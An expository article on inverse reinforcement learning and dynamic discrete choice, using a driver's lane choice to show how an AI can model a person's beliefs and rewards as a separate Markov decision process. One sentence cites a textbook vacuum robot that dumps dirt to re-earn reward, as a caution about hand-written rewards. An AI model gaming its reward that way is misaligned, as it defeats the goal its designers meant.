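# Modelling a human collaborator as a separate Markov decision process, and estimating its parameters from choices

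## Markov decision processes and inferring goals from behaviour

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of someone making a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It came out of operations research in the 1950s, which studies how to run things like supply lines and maintenance depots. Researchers now also use it in economics, ecology, health care and artificial intelligence. An AI system that works with a person can use an MDP to model that person as a decision-maker with their own beliefs and preferences, and try to estimate these from what the person does. MDPs are usually used to work out the best behaviour for a given goal, but here the system infers the goal from the behaviour.

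### The parts of the model

An MDP has five parts:

- the states, S, which are the situations that the decision-maker can be in;
- the actions, A, which are the things the decision-maker can do;
- the transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step;
- the reward function, R(s, a), a number for how good or bad that step is for the decision-maker, with costs as negative numbers;
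- the discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step that it lies in the future.

"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. If some part of the past matters, the modeller has to include it in the state.

For example, a driver might choose between two lanes, a fast one with some risk of an accident and a slow one that is safe. The state records where the car is and whether it has crashed. The actions are to stay in the lane or change to the other. The transition probabilities include the accident risk, while the reward function represents the driver's wish to arrive soon and the harm a crash would do.

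Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, as a Markov decision process. Every month, Zurcher either kept or replaced each bus's engine. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, which grew by a random amount if he kept the engine and returned to zero if he replaced it. The rewards were all costs. An engine cost more to run as its mileage rose, partly because it was more likely to break down on the road, and a replacement cost about $8,000 in labour and parts at 1985 prices.

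### Value and the Bellman equation

A policy, written π, is a rule for acting. It gives an action for every state, or a probability for each of the possible actions. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the decision-maker can expect from there on, with later rewards discounted:

V_π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

Suppose someone receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first reward counts as 1, the second as 0.9, the third as 0.81, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. This total, V, can also be found without summing the series. After the first reward, the same endless series remains, but it starts one step later and so is worth 0.9 V. Therefore V = 1 + 0.9 V, which gives V = 10.

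The shorter way is a simple case of the Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words, the value of a state to someone who acts as well as possible is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow. In symbols:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

The expression in square brackets is the action value, Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The value of a state is therefore the largest of its action values, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), and an optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q in every state. If the person in the example could instead take a single payment of 5 and nothing afterwards, the two action values would be 10 and 5, so the endless series would be the better choice. With a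 discount factor of 0.5, the series would be worth only 2, and the single payment would be better.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so one usually finds it by iteration. One starts with any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the example, a first guess of 0 leads to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, and so on towards 10. The method is slow when γ is close to 1, and the work in each round grows with the square of the number of states, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferring a reward function from behaviour may require repeating this whole process many times, because every candidate reward function has its own values and best policy.

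In most MDPs, each state has only one best action, so a perfect decision-maker would always choose the same action in a given state. People do not, so a model of them has to allow for choices that look partly random.

### When the state is hidden

Often the decision-maker cannot see the state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Karl Johan Åström described in 1965, covers this case. The world still moves from state to state as in an MDP, but the agent receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The agent therefore keeps a probability distribution over the states, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and uses it to choose actions. For example, a driver at night might put the chance of ice ahead at 10 per cent and then see the car in front skid. If cars skid there 30 per cent of the time on ice and 1 per cent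 on a dry road, the chance of ice rises to about 77 per cent. This belief about the current state is separate from the driver's beliefs about the transition probabilities, which describe what actions lead to, so the driver can be right about the ice and still wrong about how well the brakes work on it.

### The inverse problem and its two origins

So far the reward function has been an input, but in many practical cases nobody knows it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who looks at the treatments physicians pick, and an engineer who records expert drivers in traffic. Each has a log of states, actions and next states, but no record of the rewards. The task is to find a reward function that would make the logged behaviour sensible.

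In econometrics, the statistical branch of economics, the problem goes back to Rust's study of how Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. Operations researchers had long worked out replacement schedules from assumed costs. Rust called his task the "inverse" of theirs because he took Zurcher's replacements as given and estimated the costs and the process of wear that would make them optimal. He had maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, and used 104 of the buses for the estimates. The records did not show how often buses had broken down, and could not have shown what Zurcher thought a breakdown cost the company in passengers' goodwill. Rust could not estimate these items separately, but he could estimate the total operating cost, including them, as Zurcher perceived it.

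The simplest version of the model implied that Zurcher should replace every engine at the same mileage, but the actual replacements came anywhere between 82,400 and 387,300 miles. Rust concluded that Zurcher was also acting on factors missing from the records, and included those factors in the decision problem itself. The family of models that developed from this work is called dynamic discrete choice.

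Machine learning researchers took up the question later, drawing on robotics and animal behaviour as much as on economics. Stuart Russell published a three-page outline, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains a program to earn a reward by trial and error, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. Ng and Russell intended IRL to help scientists find out what a person or an animal is trying to achieve, and to give engineers a reward function for training a machine.

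Ng and Russell gave three algorithms, two for when the observer knows the entire policy and one for the more realistic case of a limited number of recorded episodes. All three face the same difficulty, because many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. To choose among the candidates, they preferred reward functions under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. They offered this as a natural heuristic, and it does not prove that the person had that reward function.

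The two fields developed their own vocabularies and methods, although Russell's 1998 outline already cited Rust. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) noted that econometricians had reached the same formula for choice probabilities as one branch of IRL through a completely different analysis, and called for more exchange between the communities. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust treat dynamic discrete choice and IRL as one problem because both use an MDP to infer preferences from sequences of choices. Economists attribute the apparent randomness of choices to influences the observer cannot see, whereas in IRL models the agent randomises on purpose. Kang proves that, in the standard versions of the two models, the same reward function produces the same behaviour once the amount of randomness matches, so no quantity of logged choices could distinguish the models.

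Economists and machine learning researchers use the answer differently. Economists mostly want to predict behaviour under conditions that have not yet occurred. One of Rawat and Rust's examples is Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has changed it so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other tax rates. Machine learning researchers mostly want a machine that performs a task the way a person would want.

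### Why an AI that helps a person needs the answer

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem of making an AI serve a person's goals as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive rewards according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first.

The obvious alternative is to write the reward function by hand, but this is hard to get right. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward whenever it cleans up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. Driving is a more serious case, because drivers weigh many things at once and could not state the trade-offs exactly. For this reason, Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), proposed learning those trade-offs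 from demonstrations. Inference of this kind now works on a very large scale. Rawat and Rust report that Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and that recommendations based on the result improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The AI could also copy the person without inferring a reward function, as in imitation learning. This method fits a rule from states to actions, much as an image classifier learns to label pictures. An advantage is that it doesn't need to assume the person's actions were good, whereas every method that infers a reward function has to assume something about how the person's choices relate to what the person wants.

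However, a copied rule depends on the circumstances in which the person acted. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged ant. A program that had learned to match demonstrations of walking failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of the legs. With a reward function recovered from demonstrations, the ant could learn a new way to crawl. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues more generally that a reward function is a compact statement of preferences, which another agent can use unchanged if it has the same goals and surroundings, or as a starting point if these differ a little.

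Imitation does even worse when the person is mistaken. Suppose the driver keeps to the slow lane because they greatly overestimate how common accidents are in the fast lane. An AI that imitates the driver will also keep to the slow lane, however good its own accident figures are. If the AI has instead worked out how the driver weighs time against safety, it can combine those preferences with the better figures and take the fast lane, as the driver would with the same information.

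Professionals also make mistakes of this sort. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025), in which the state is the score within a game, the action is the direction of the serve, and the reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The study argues that the servers play less well than they could because they have distorted beliefs about how serve direction affects their chance of winning. A program that learned to serve by copying them would reproduce the error.

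In tennis, an observer can assume the player's reward is known and attribute poor choices to mistaken beliefs. With the driver, the AI has to find out both the reward function and the driver's estimate of the accident risk, because a driver who dreads accidents more than most people might keep to the slow lane without being mistaken about anything.

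## Representing the human as a second decision process

To allow for both explanations of the driver's choice, an AI has to describe the driver's view of the road separately from its own. It can do this with two Markov decision processes:

- the AI's process: (S, A, T_A, R_A, γ);
- the human's process: (S, A, T_H, R_H, γ).

The human's and the AI's decision processes have the same states S, actions A and discount factor γ. For example, an AI that could take the wheel would face the same road and the same choice of lanes as the driver. The transition probabilities and the rewards can differ. The human acts on the transition probabilities T_H, called the believed dynamics, while the AI uses T_A. Their reward functions are R_H and R_A.

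The human's action values come entirely from the human's own process:

Q_H(s, a) = Σₛ′ T_H(s′ | s, a) [ R_H(s, a, s′) + γ V_H(s′) ].

In this version of the Bellman equation, the reward also depends on the next state, s′. If it depended only on the state and the action, the reward for entering the fast lane would have to be an average over arriving safely and crashing, so it would depend on the driver's estimate of the accident risk. Using R_H(s, a, s′) separates how bad a crash would be for the driver, which is part of the reward function, from how likely the driver thinks a crash is, which is part of T_H.

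### The road example

Suppose the driver chooses a lane once per trip. Arriving by the fast lane is worth 10 to the driver and an accident is worth −81, while the slow lane gives a sure 6. The true chance of an accident in the fast lane is 0.01, but the driver believes it is 0.10. Each trip is a single step, so discounting has no effect.

With the driver's figure, the fast lane is worth

0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−81) = 0.9,

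which is less than 6, so the driver goes slow. With the same rewards and the true figure, it is worth

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−81) = 9.09.

The mistaken belief therefore lowers the driver's average reward by 3.09 per trip. A smaller mistake might not have lowered it at all. If the accident chance is p, the fast lane is worth 10 − 91p, which falls below 6 only when p is above about 0.044. A driver who believed the chance was 0.04, four times the true value, would still pick the better lane.

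Underestimating the chance can be worse than overestimating it. If the true chance were 0.10 and the driver believed it was 0.01, the driver would take the fast lane expecting 9.09 but would get 0.9 on average, 5.1 less than in the slow lane.

### Three sets of transition probabilities

The true dynamics, T*, are the probabilities with which actions lead to next states. T_A can differ from T*, as T_H can. If the true accident chance were 0.10 and the AI used 0.01, the driver would be right to go slow, and the AI would mistake its own error for the driver's. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, therefore consider an observer who initially doesn't know the true dynamics, the believed dynamics or the reward function, and has to estimate all three.

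The human chooses an action using T_H, but the next state comes from T*. The probability of seeing action a and then next state s′ is therefore a product:

P(a, s′ | s) = π_H(a | s; T_H, R_H) × T*(s′ | s, a).

Herman and colleagues point out that the human's beliefs and rewards affect only the first factor, and the true dynamics affect only the second. If a log contains 1,000 trips in the fast lane and 10 accidents, the AI can estimate that the true chance of an accident there is about 0.01. It can infer what the driver expected only from the driver's choice of lane, not from those outcomes.

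The usual way to learn transition probabilities is to fit a model to recorded next states. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, explain that this fails for the dynamics a person believes in, because the next states the person expected may never have happened. They mention that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who makes this mistake while steering a vehicle will brake too late. The log will show the vehicle overshooting, so the AI has to infer from the late braking that the person expected it to stop sooner.

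The AI may also have no outcomes to learn from. A driver who always keeps to the slow lane leaves no record of how dangerous the fast lane is. Herman and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of demonstrations, which mostly show desired behaviour in desired states. An AI that assumed the driver's beliefs were correct could treat the avoidance as evidence that the fast lane is dangerous. Once T_H is separate from T*, the AI can no longer make this inference and needs accident figures from another source.

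Economists call the assumption that T_H equals T* "rational expectations". Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning usually make the same assumption, as *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes.

An AI that drops this assumption still has only an estimate of T_H. Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, distinguish the human's model from the AI's estimate of it. They reviewed systems that try to correct people's models of a task, and found that all of them implicitly treated the model and the estimate as identical. If the estimate is wrong, such a system may try to correct a mistake that the person never made.

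### Four ways in which the two processes can compare

The human's beliefs and rewards can each be the same as the AI's or different, which gives four cases. Throughout the table, the AI uses an accident chance of 0.01 and an accident reward of −81, and the slow lane is worth 6.

| Case | Chance the driver believes | Driver's reward for an accident | Value of the fast lane to the driver | Driver's choice |
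|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same beliefs, same reward | 0.01 | −81 | 9.09 | fast |
| Different beliefs only | 0.10 | −81 | 0.9 | slow |
| Different reward only | 0.01 | −500 | 4.9 | slow |
| Both different | 0.03 | −200 | 3.7 | slow |

The cooperative game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is an example of the first case, although the robot still has to learn the shared reward function.

*Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) presents a model in which only beliefs differ, with one reward function and two transition models. In one simulation, which closely resembles the road example, a human overestimates the accident risk on a highway and so prefers a slower lane than is best.

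*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) presents behaviour model reinforcement learning, in which the human knows the true transition probabilities but may have different rewards. For example, someone may find physical therapy so unpleasant that they skip it and never recover the use of a shoulder. The human's discount factor can also vary, since someone who gives little weight to the future may skip therapy for that reason.

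In this case it matters whose reward function the AI should serve, and that cannot be settled mathematically. Nofshin and colleagues reward their AI when the person reaches the goal, which is reasonable if the person came to therapy wanting a working shoulder. But for the driver in the third row of the table, an accident really is worth −500 and the slow lane is the better choice. An AI that pushed for the fast lane because its own figure was −81 would do harm.

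In the last row, neither difference alone would make the driver choose the slow lane. The fast lane would be worth 7.27 with a believed chance of 0.03 and the AI's reward function, and 7.9 with the true chance and an accident reward of −200. An AI that tried to explain the choice by beliefs alone would wrongly conclude that the driver put the chance above 0.044, and one that used rewards alone would wrongly conclude that the driver's accident reward was below −390. Herman and colleagues' method can handle this case, and so can the one in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020), which infers an agent's reward function together with the dynamics that the agent assumes.

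### When the human and the AI both act

So far, only the driver has acted. If the AI acts as well, the next state depends on both actions, and the human's beliefs about the world have to include beliefs about the AI. Let P_H(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) be the joint transition model that the human believes, which gives the chance of each next state after a human action a_H and an AI action a_A. Let ρ(a_A | s) be the AI policy that the human expects. Then

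T_H(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ ρ(a_A | s) P_H(s′ | s, a_H, a_A),

where the sum runs over the AI's possible actions.

For example, suppose the car has an AI that can brake in an emergency. The driver believes that the accident chance in the fast lane is 0.02 if the AI brakes when it should and 0.12 if it doesn't, and expects it to do so 20 per cent of the time. The believed chance is then 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.10, as in the original example. Suppose the AI then becomes more dependable, and the driver eventually expects it to brake when it should 80 per cent of the time. The believed chance falls to 0.04, the fast lane becomes worth 6.36, and the driver changes lanes. The driver dislikes accidents as much as before and holds the same beliefs about the accident chance with and without the braking. An AI that stored 0.10 as a fixed fact about the driver would now predict the wrong lane.

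*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies this effect in a maze. The human walks towards a target that the AI does not know, and the AI decides which doors to unlock. Each AI policy gives the human a different MDP to plan in, so the human's route changes with the doors. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method, applied to the human's routes in three such mazes, estimated different rewards for each maze, although the human's reward function was the same in all of them.

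In that study, the AI commits to a policy before each round and the human knows what it is, so ρ is the AI's actual policy. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, instead assume that the human plans as if the robot will do nothing. This assumption suits someone who does not realise that the robot is guiding them.

People who can watch an AI often form expectations somewhere between these two. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI who need both an extinguisher and a hydrant to put out a fire, and who cannot talk. The hydrant is closer to the person. If the AI assumes that the person will head for the hydrant whatever the AI does, it must make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if the person will notice the AI moving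 towards the hydrant and go for the extinguisher instead, the pair can finish sooner.

They model the person as assigning a probability to each goal the AI might have and updating these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the AI's moves. In experiments with nearly 1,000 online participants, they first tested their models of people's behaviour and beliefs, then paired people with different AI agents in a game on an 8-by-8 grid. Each pair scored only if both players reached goals of the same type. Agents that modelled people's beliefs about them did better with human partners than agents that modelled only people's behaviour, or neither. However, the game was simple, and the model allows only one level of reasoning, in which the person thinks about the AI's goal but assumes that the AI is not thinking about them. Zahedi and colleagues also leave out deeper levels, arguing that people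 seldom use many of them in practice.

An AI that may change its own behaviour would do better to estimate P_H and ρ separately, because it could then predict how the person's choices will change in response. But while the AI follows a single policy, the person's choices depend only on the combination of P_H and ρ, so the AI cannot estimate each one from those choices alone.

### The human as part of the AI's environment

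The same kind of averaging works from the AI's side. What happens after the AI acts depends partly on what the human does, so the human's policy becomes part of the AI's environment. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, write this down for an assistant that gives advice and leaves the decision to the person. In the notation used here, the transition probabilities that the assistant faces are

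T(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, a_A; θ) T_A(s′ | s, a_H),

where a_A is the advice, the sum runs over the human's possible actions, and θ stands for everything that the assistant does not know about the human. This can include both R_H and T_H. The believed dynamics appear only inside the human's policy, because they affect what the human does. The consequences of the human's action follow the AI's own dynamics, which De Peuter and Kaski assume to be correct.

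Suppose the AI recommends the fast lane. A driver who correctly believes that the accident chance is 0.01 would accept 90 per cent of the time, and a driver who wrongly believes that it is 0.10 would accept 10 per cent of the time. The recommendation then leads to an accident with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the first driver and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for the second.

The AI does not know which driver it is advising, so θ is a hidden variable, and the AI's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. Each response to the advice is an observation. If the AI initially assigned the two drivers equal probability, one refusal would raise the probability of the mistaken driver to 0.9.

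The hidden variable can have far more than two possible values. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The hidden variable was the house the player wanted, out of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, and the assistant inferred it from the player's actions. In one case the assistant had built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

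This approach needs a human policy that stays the same whatever the AI plans to do. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a cooking task. A person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and a robot helps prepare it without knowing which. If the person chooses ingredients based only on the recipe and what is already prepared, the robot can treat the person as part of the environment. But the person may pick a tomato first because only the soup needs tomatoes and they expect the robot to understand the hint. The person's choice then depends on how the robot plans to respond, so the robot's environment changes with its own plan, and the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP.

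Hints also change what the robot should learn from other actions. Both recipes contain bread, so the robot normally learns little about which one the person wants when they start with bread. But if people who want soup always start with a tomato, the robot can infer that a person who starts with bread wants a sandwich. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the general point that the robot's updates depend on the person's entire policy as well as on the action it sees.

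### What the representation leaves out

The human's process has the same states and actions as the AI's, but a person may see the situation differently. A driver who has heard a strange noise from the brakes acts on information that the AI's states might not include. The AI would then have to attribute the driver's extra caution to a belief about the road or a stronger dislike of accidents. Nofshin and colleagues mention that a person's perception of the states and actions could be wrong, but they assume in their model that it is right.

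The representation also leaves out people's uncertainty about their own beliefs. One driver may be sure that the accident chance is 0.10, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. Both would value a single trip in the fast lane at 0.9. But over many trips, the second driver has a good reason to look up the accident figures, because learning that the chance is 0.01 would be worth 3.09 on every later trip. Tian and colleagues assume that people plan with their current best estimate and ignore how unsure they are of it, so the human in their model has no such reason.

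Finally, T_H and R_H do not change over time. Reddy and colleagues consider fixed beliefs reasonable for someone who has practised with a robot and still finds it hard to control. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists several methods that allow for uncertain or mistaken people and notes that all of them keep the person's policy fixed. But a driver who starts using the fast lane and has no accident for a year will probably stop believing that the chance of an accident is 0.10. If the AI fits one set of beliefs to the whole year, those beliefs may not match the driver's at any point in it.

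## The assumption of optimal behaviour and the likelihood it gives

The two processes describe what the driver believes and wants. To learn about either from the driver's choices, an AI also needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns beliefs and a reward function into choices. The standard rule is that people choose the best action, or nearly the best, according to their own T_H and R_H. The driver who keeps to the slow lane loses 3.09 per trip on average but still counts as optimal, because the slow lane would be better if the accident chance were 0.10. Reddy and colleagues' core assumption is that people's actions are near-optimal under the dynamics they believe in, even if those actions work badly in the real world.

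### Strict optimality

In the strictest version, the person always takes an action with the highest value, and every other action has probability zero. Suppose the driver takes the slow lane on 994 trips and the fast lane on 6. If the believed accident chance is 0.10 and the accident reward is −81, those 6 trips are impossible under the model, so the whole record has probability zero, however well the model fits the other 994 trips.

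Almost every other combination of belief and reward fails in the same way. The exceptions make the two lanes exactly equal in value, such as a believed chance of 4/91 with an accident reward of −81. These combinations don't determine how often the driver will use each lane. Rawat and Rust call the problem statistical degeneracy.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

The usual remedy is to make better actions likelier instead of certain. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action a with probability

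π_H(a | s) = exp(Q_H(s, a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q_H(s, a′)/σ).

The number σ is the temperature parameter. In the road example, the slow lane is worth 6 to the driver and the fast lane 0.9, a gap of 5.1. At a temperature of 1, the driver takes the slow lane with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−5.1)) = 0.994, and so takes the fast lane on about 6 trips in 1,000. At a temperature of 5, the probability of taking the slow lane falls to 0.735. As σ approaches zero, the rule becomes strict optimality, and as σ grows, the probability of each lane approaches one half. Doubling both the temperature and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so many methods set σ to 1 and measure rewards on that scale.

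When a problem involves a sequence of choices, the modeller also has to decide what people expect of their own later choices. Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, put the ordinary action values into the likelihood formula, so the modelled person can make mistakes now but plans as if all their later choices will be optimal.

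Maximum causal entropy, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, removes this inconsistency. The person maximises reward plus a bonus of σ times the entropy of their choices, −Σₐ π_H(a | s) log π_H(a | s), which is larger the more evenly they spread their choices over the actions. The best policy is then exactly the Boltzmann formula, with values from the "soft" Bellman equation:

Q_H(s, a) = Σₛ′ T_H(s′ | s, a) [ R_H(s, a, s′) + γ V_H(s′) ],

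V_H(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q_H(s, a)/σ).

This equation differs from the ordinary one only in its second line, which replaces the maximum over actions. The soft value always exceeds the maximum, by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions. For the driver it is 6.006 instead of 6, because taking the fast lane 6 times in 1,000 lowers the average reward per trip by 0.031 but adds an entropy bonus of 0.037.

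Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the rule another way. An observer records the total of each relevant feature over the person's behaviour, such as minutes on the road. Many policies would produce the same totals, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes no more regularity than is needed to match them. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, this gives the same policy as the entropy bonus.

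"Causal" means that the entropy covers only the person's choices, not the randomness of the world. Ziebart's earlier method, from 2008, scored whole trajectories and suits problems without randomness. Gleave and Toyer warn that a simple extension of it to uncertain outcomes implies risk-seeking behaviour. In the road example, the extended formula weights each outcome by its probability times the exponential of its reward, which gives 0.90 × e¹⁰ ≈ 19,800 for a safe arrival by the fast lane, e⁶ ≈ 403 for the slow lane, and almost nothing for an accident. It would predict the fast lane on 98 per cent of trips, although the driver expects one fast-lane trip in ten to end in an accident worth −81.

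### Influences that the observer cannot see

Economists derive the Boltzmann formula by assuming that people choose optimally. The reward for each action includes an extra term ε(a), which the person knows and the observer doesn't. The person always picks the action with the largest Q_H(s, a) + ε(a). If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, the probability that the person picks a given action is exactly the Boltzmann probability. Daniel McFadden used this model for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in his work on bus engines.

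On this reading, the driver takes the fast lane on days when they are late or a lorry is blocking the slow one. Such influences must favour the fast lane by more than 5.1, which happens on 0.6 per cent of trips. The temperature now measures the size of the unseen influences. The soft value is what the driver can expect before knowing what the day is like, and it exceeds 6 because the driver can take advantage of the unusual days.

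Rawat and Rust concede that the assumptions behind the formula are restrictive. The unseen influences must be independent from one step to the next given the state, and a driver who is running late all week violates this assumption. Economists accept the Gumbel distribution largely because it makes the calculation easy, whereas a normal distribution would give no such formula.

Kang proved that no record of choices can show which reading is right, but the difference still matters for an AI meant to help the driver. If the 6 fast trips were slips, the AI could reasonably have steered the driver back to the slow lane. If the driver was late on those days, they chose correctly, and steering them back would have got in their way. Rawat and Rust favour the economists' account because they see no clear reason why people would value randomness for its own sake.

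### The likelihood of a sequence of choices

A behavioural model lets the AI calculate how probable a record of states and actions would be under any candidate T_H and R_H. This probability, as a function of the candidate, is the likelihood. For a whole record, it multiplies the one-step probability, π_H times T*, over all the steps:

P(record) = Πₜ π_H(aₜ | sₜ; T_H, R_H) × T*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Taking logarithms turns the product into two sums:

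log P(record) = Σₜ log π_H(aₜ | sₜ; T_H, R_H) + Σₜ log T*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The second sum contains neither T_H nor R_H, so it is the same for every candidate and cannot affect which one fits best. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) drops it for this reason when estimating a person's beliefs and rewards together.

For the driver's 1,000 trips, the first sum is 994 × log 0.994 + 6 × log 0.006, or about −36.7. If one of the fast trips had ended in an accident, the second sum would be about 4.6 lower for every candidate.

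### What rational expectations adds

Under rational expectations, the same transition probabilities appear in both sums, so the recorded outcomes are evidence about what the person believes. Econometricians often estimate the transition probabilities from the outcomes, hold them fixed, and then estimate the reward function from the choices. The outcomes still drop out of this last step because, as *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) notes, their probabilities do not depend on the reward parameters.

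The assumption removes many unknowns. With 10 states and 2 actions, T_H has 180 free probabilities, while the person's policy has only 10. But the assumption also determines what the AI will conclude about the reward. If accident records give a chance of 0.01 and the AI assumes the driver believes that figure, it must infer an accident reward of −900 to explain the same choices, since 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−900) = 0.9. A believed chance of 0.10 with a reward of −81 has the same likelihood, so the AI cannot tell from the choices alone which is right.

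Weaker assumptions are possible. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies a decision-maker who acts optimally on a model that may be wrong but must be consistent with the data their own behaviour produces. A driver who never enters the fast lane could keep believing that its accident chance is 0.10, because none of their trips would contradict it. Wei and colleagues put an adjustable weight, λ, on how well T_H predicts the recorded outcomes. When λ is zero, this term does not constrain the beliefs, and a large λ pulls them towards the recorded transitions.

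### The estimation loop

Rust introduced the standard procedure, the nested fixed point algorithm, in his study of bus engines. With the believed dynamics included among the unknowns, it runs as follows:

1. Guess the parameters of T_H and R_H.
2. Solve the soft Bellman equation under the guessed T_H to get the action values.
3. Turn the action values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula.
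4. Score the guess by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the recorded actions.
5. Change the parameters in the direction that raises the score, and return to step 2 until no small change raises it.

In the simplest case, the AI already knows that the driver believes in an accident chance of 0.10, and only the accident reward is missing. Three guesses give these scores for the 1,000 trips:

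| Guessed accident reward | Value of the fast lane | Predicted probability of the slow lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 5 | 0.731 | −319.3 |
| −81 | 0.9 | 0.994 | −36.7 |
| −120 | −3 | 0.9999 | −54.1 |

A reward of −40 would lead to about 269 fast trips, far more than the 6 recorded, while −120 would lead to fewer than one. The reward with the best score is very close to −81. Gleave and Toyer show that when the person's beliefs are correct and the reward is a weighted sum of features, step 5 changes each weight in proportion to the difference between its feature's recorded total and the total predicted under the current guess.

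Step 2 takes the most computation, because every new guess needs its own solution. Economists usually solve the Bellman equation by Newton's method, which takes few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states. In 2012, Su and Judd proposed searching for the action values and the parameters at the same time, with the Bellman equation as a constraint, and reported a large gain in speed. Rawat and Rust attribute that gain to a slow solver in the comparison, and say that the two approaches take roughly equal time when both use a good solver.

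### Starting from observed choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller found a way in 1993 to avoid the repeated solutions. Taking logarithms of the Boltzmann formula gives

Q_H(s, a) − Q_H(s, a′) = σ log [ π_H(a | s) / π_H(a′ | s) ],

so the frequencies of two actions reveal the difference between their values. For the driver, log(994/6) = 5.11, which is almost exactly the true gap, and the calculation involves no Bellman equation and no assumption about the driver's beliefs.

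The second step works back from values to rewards. The observed frequencies show what the person will do in later states, so the AI no longer has to search for the best policy there. It only has to solve a set of linear equations, and it can do this once at the start if the reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a modern version, in which an ordinary classifier estimates the choice probabilities and standard regression methods complete the estimation. This step needs transition probabilities. Two-step methods normally take them from the recorded outcomes, and so rely on rational expectations.

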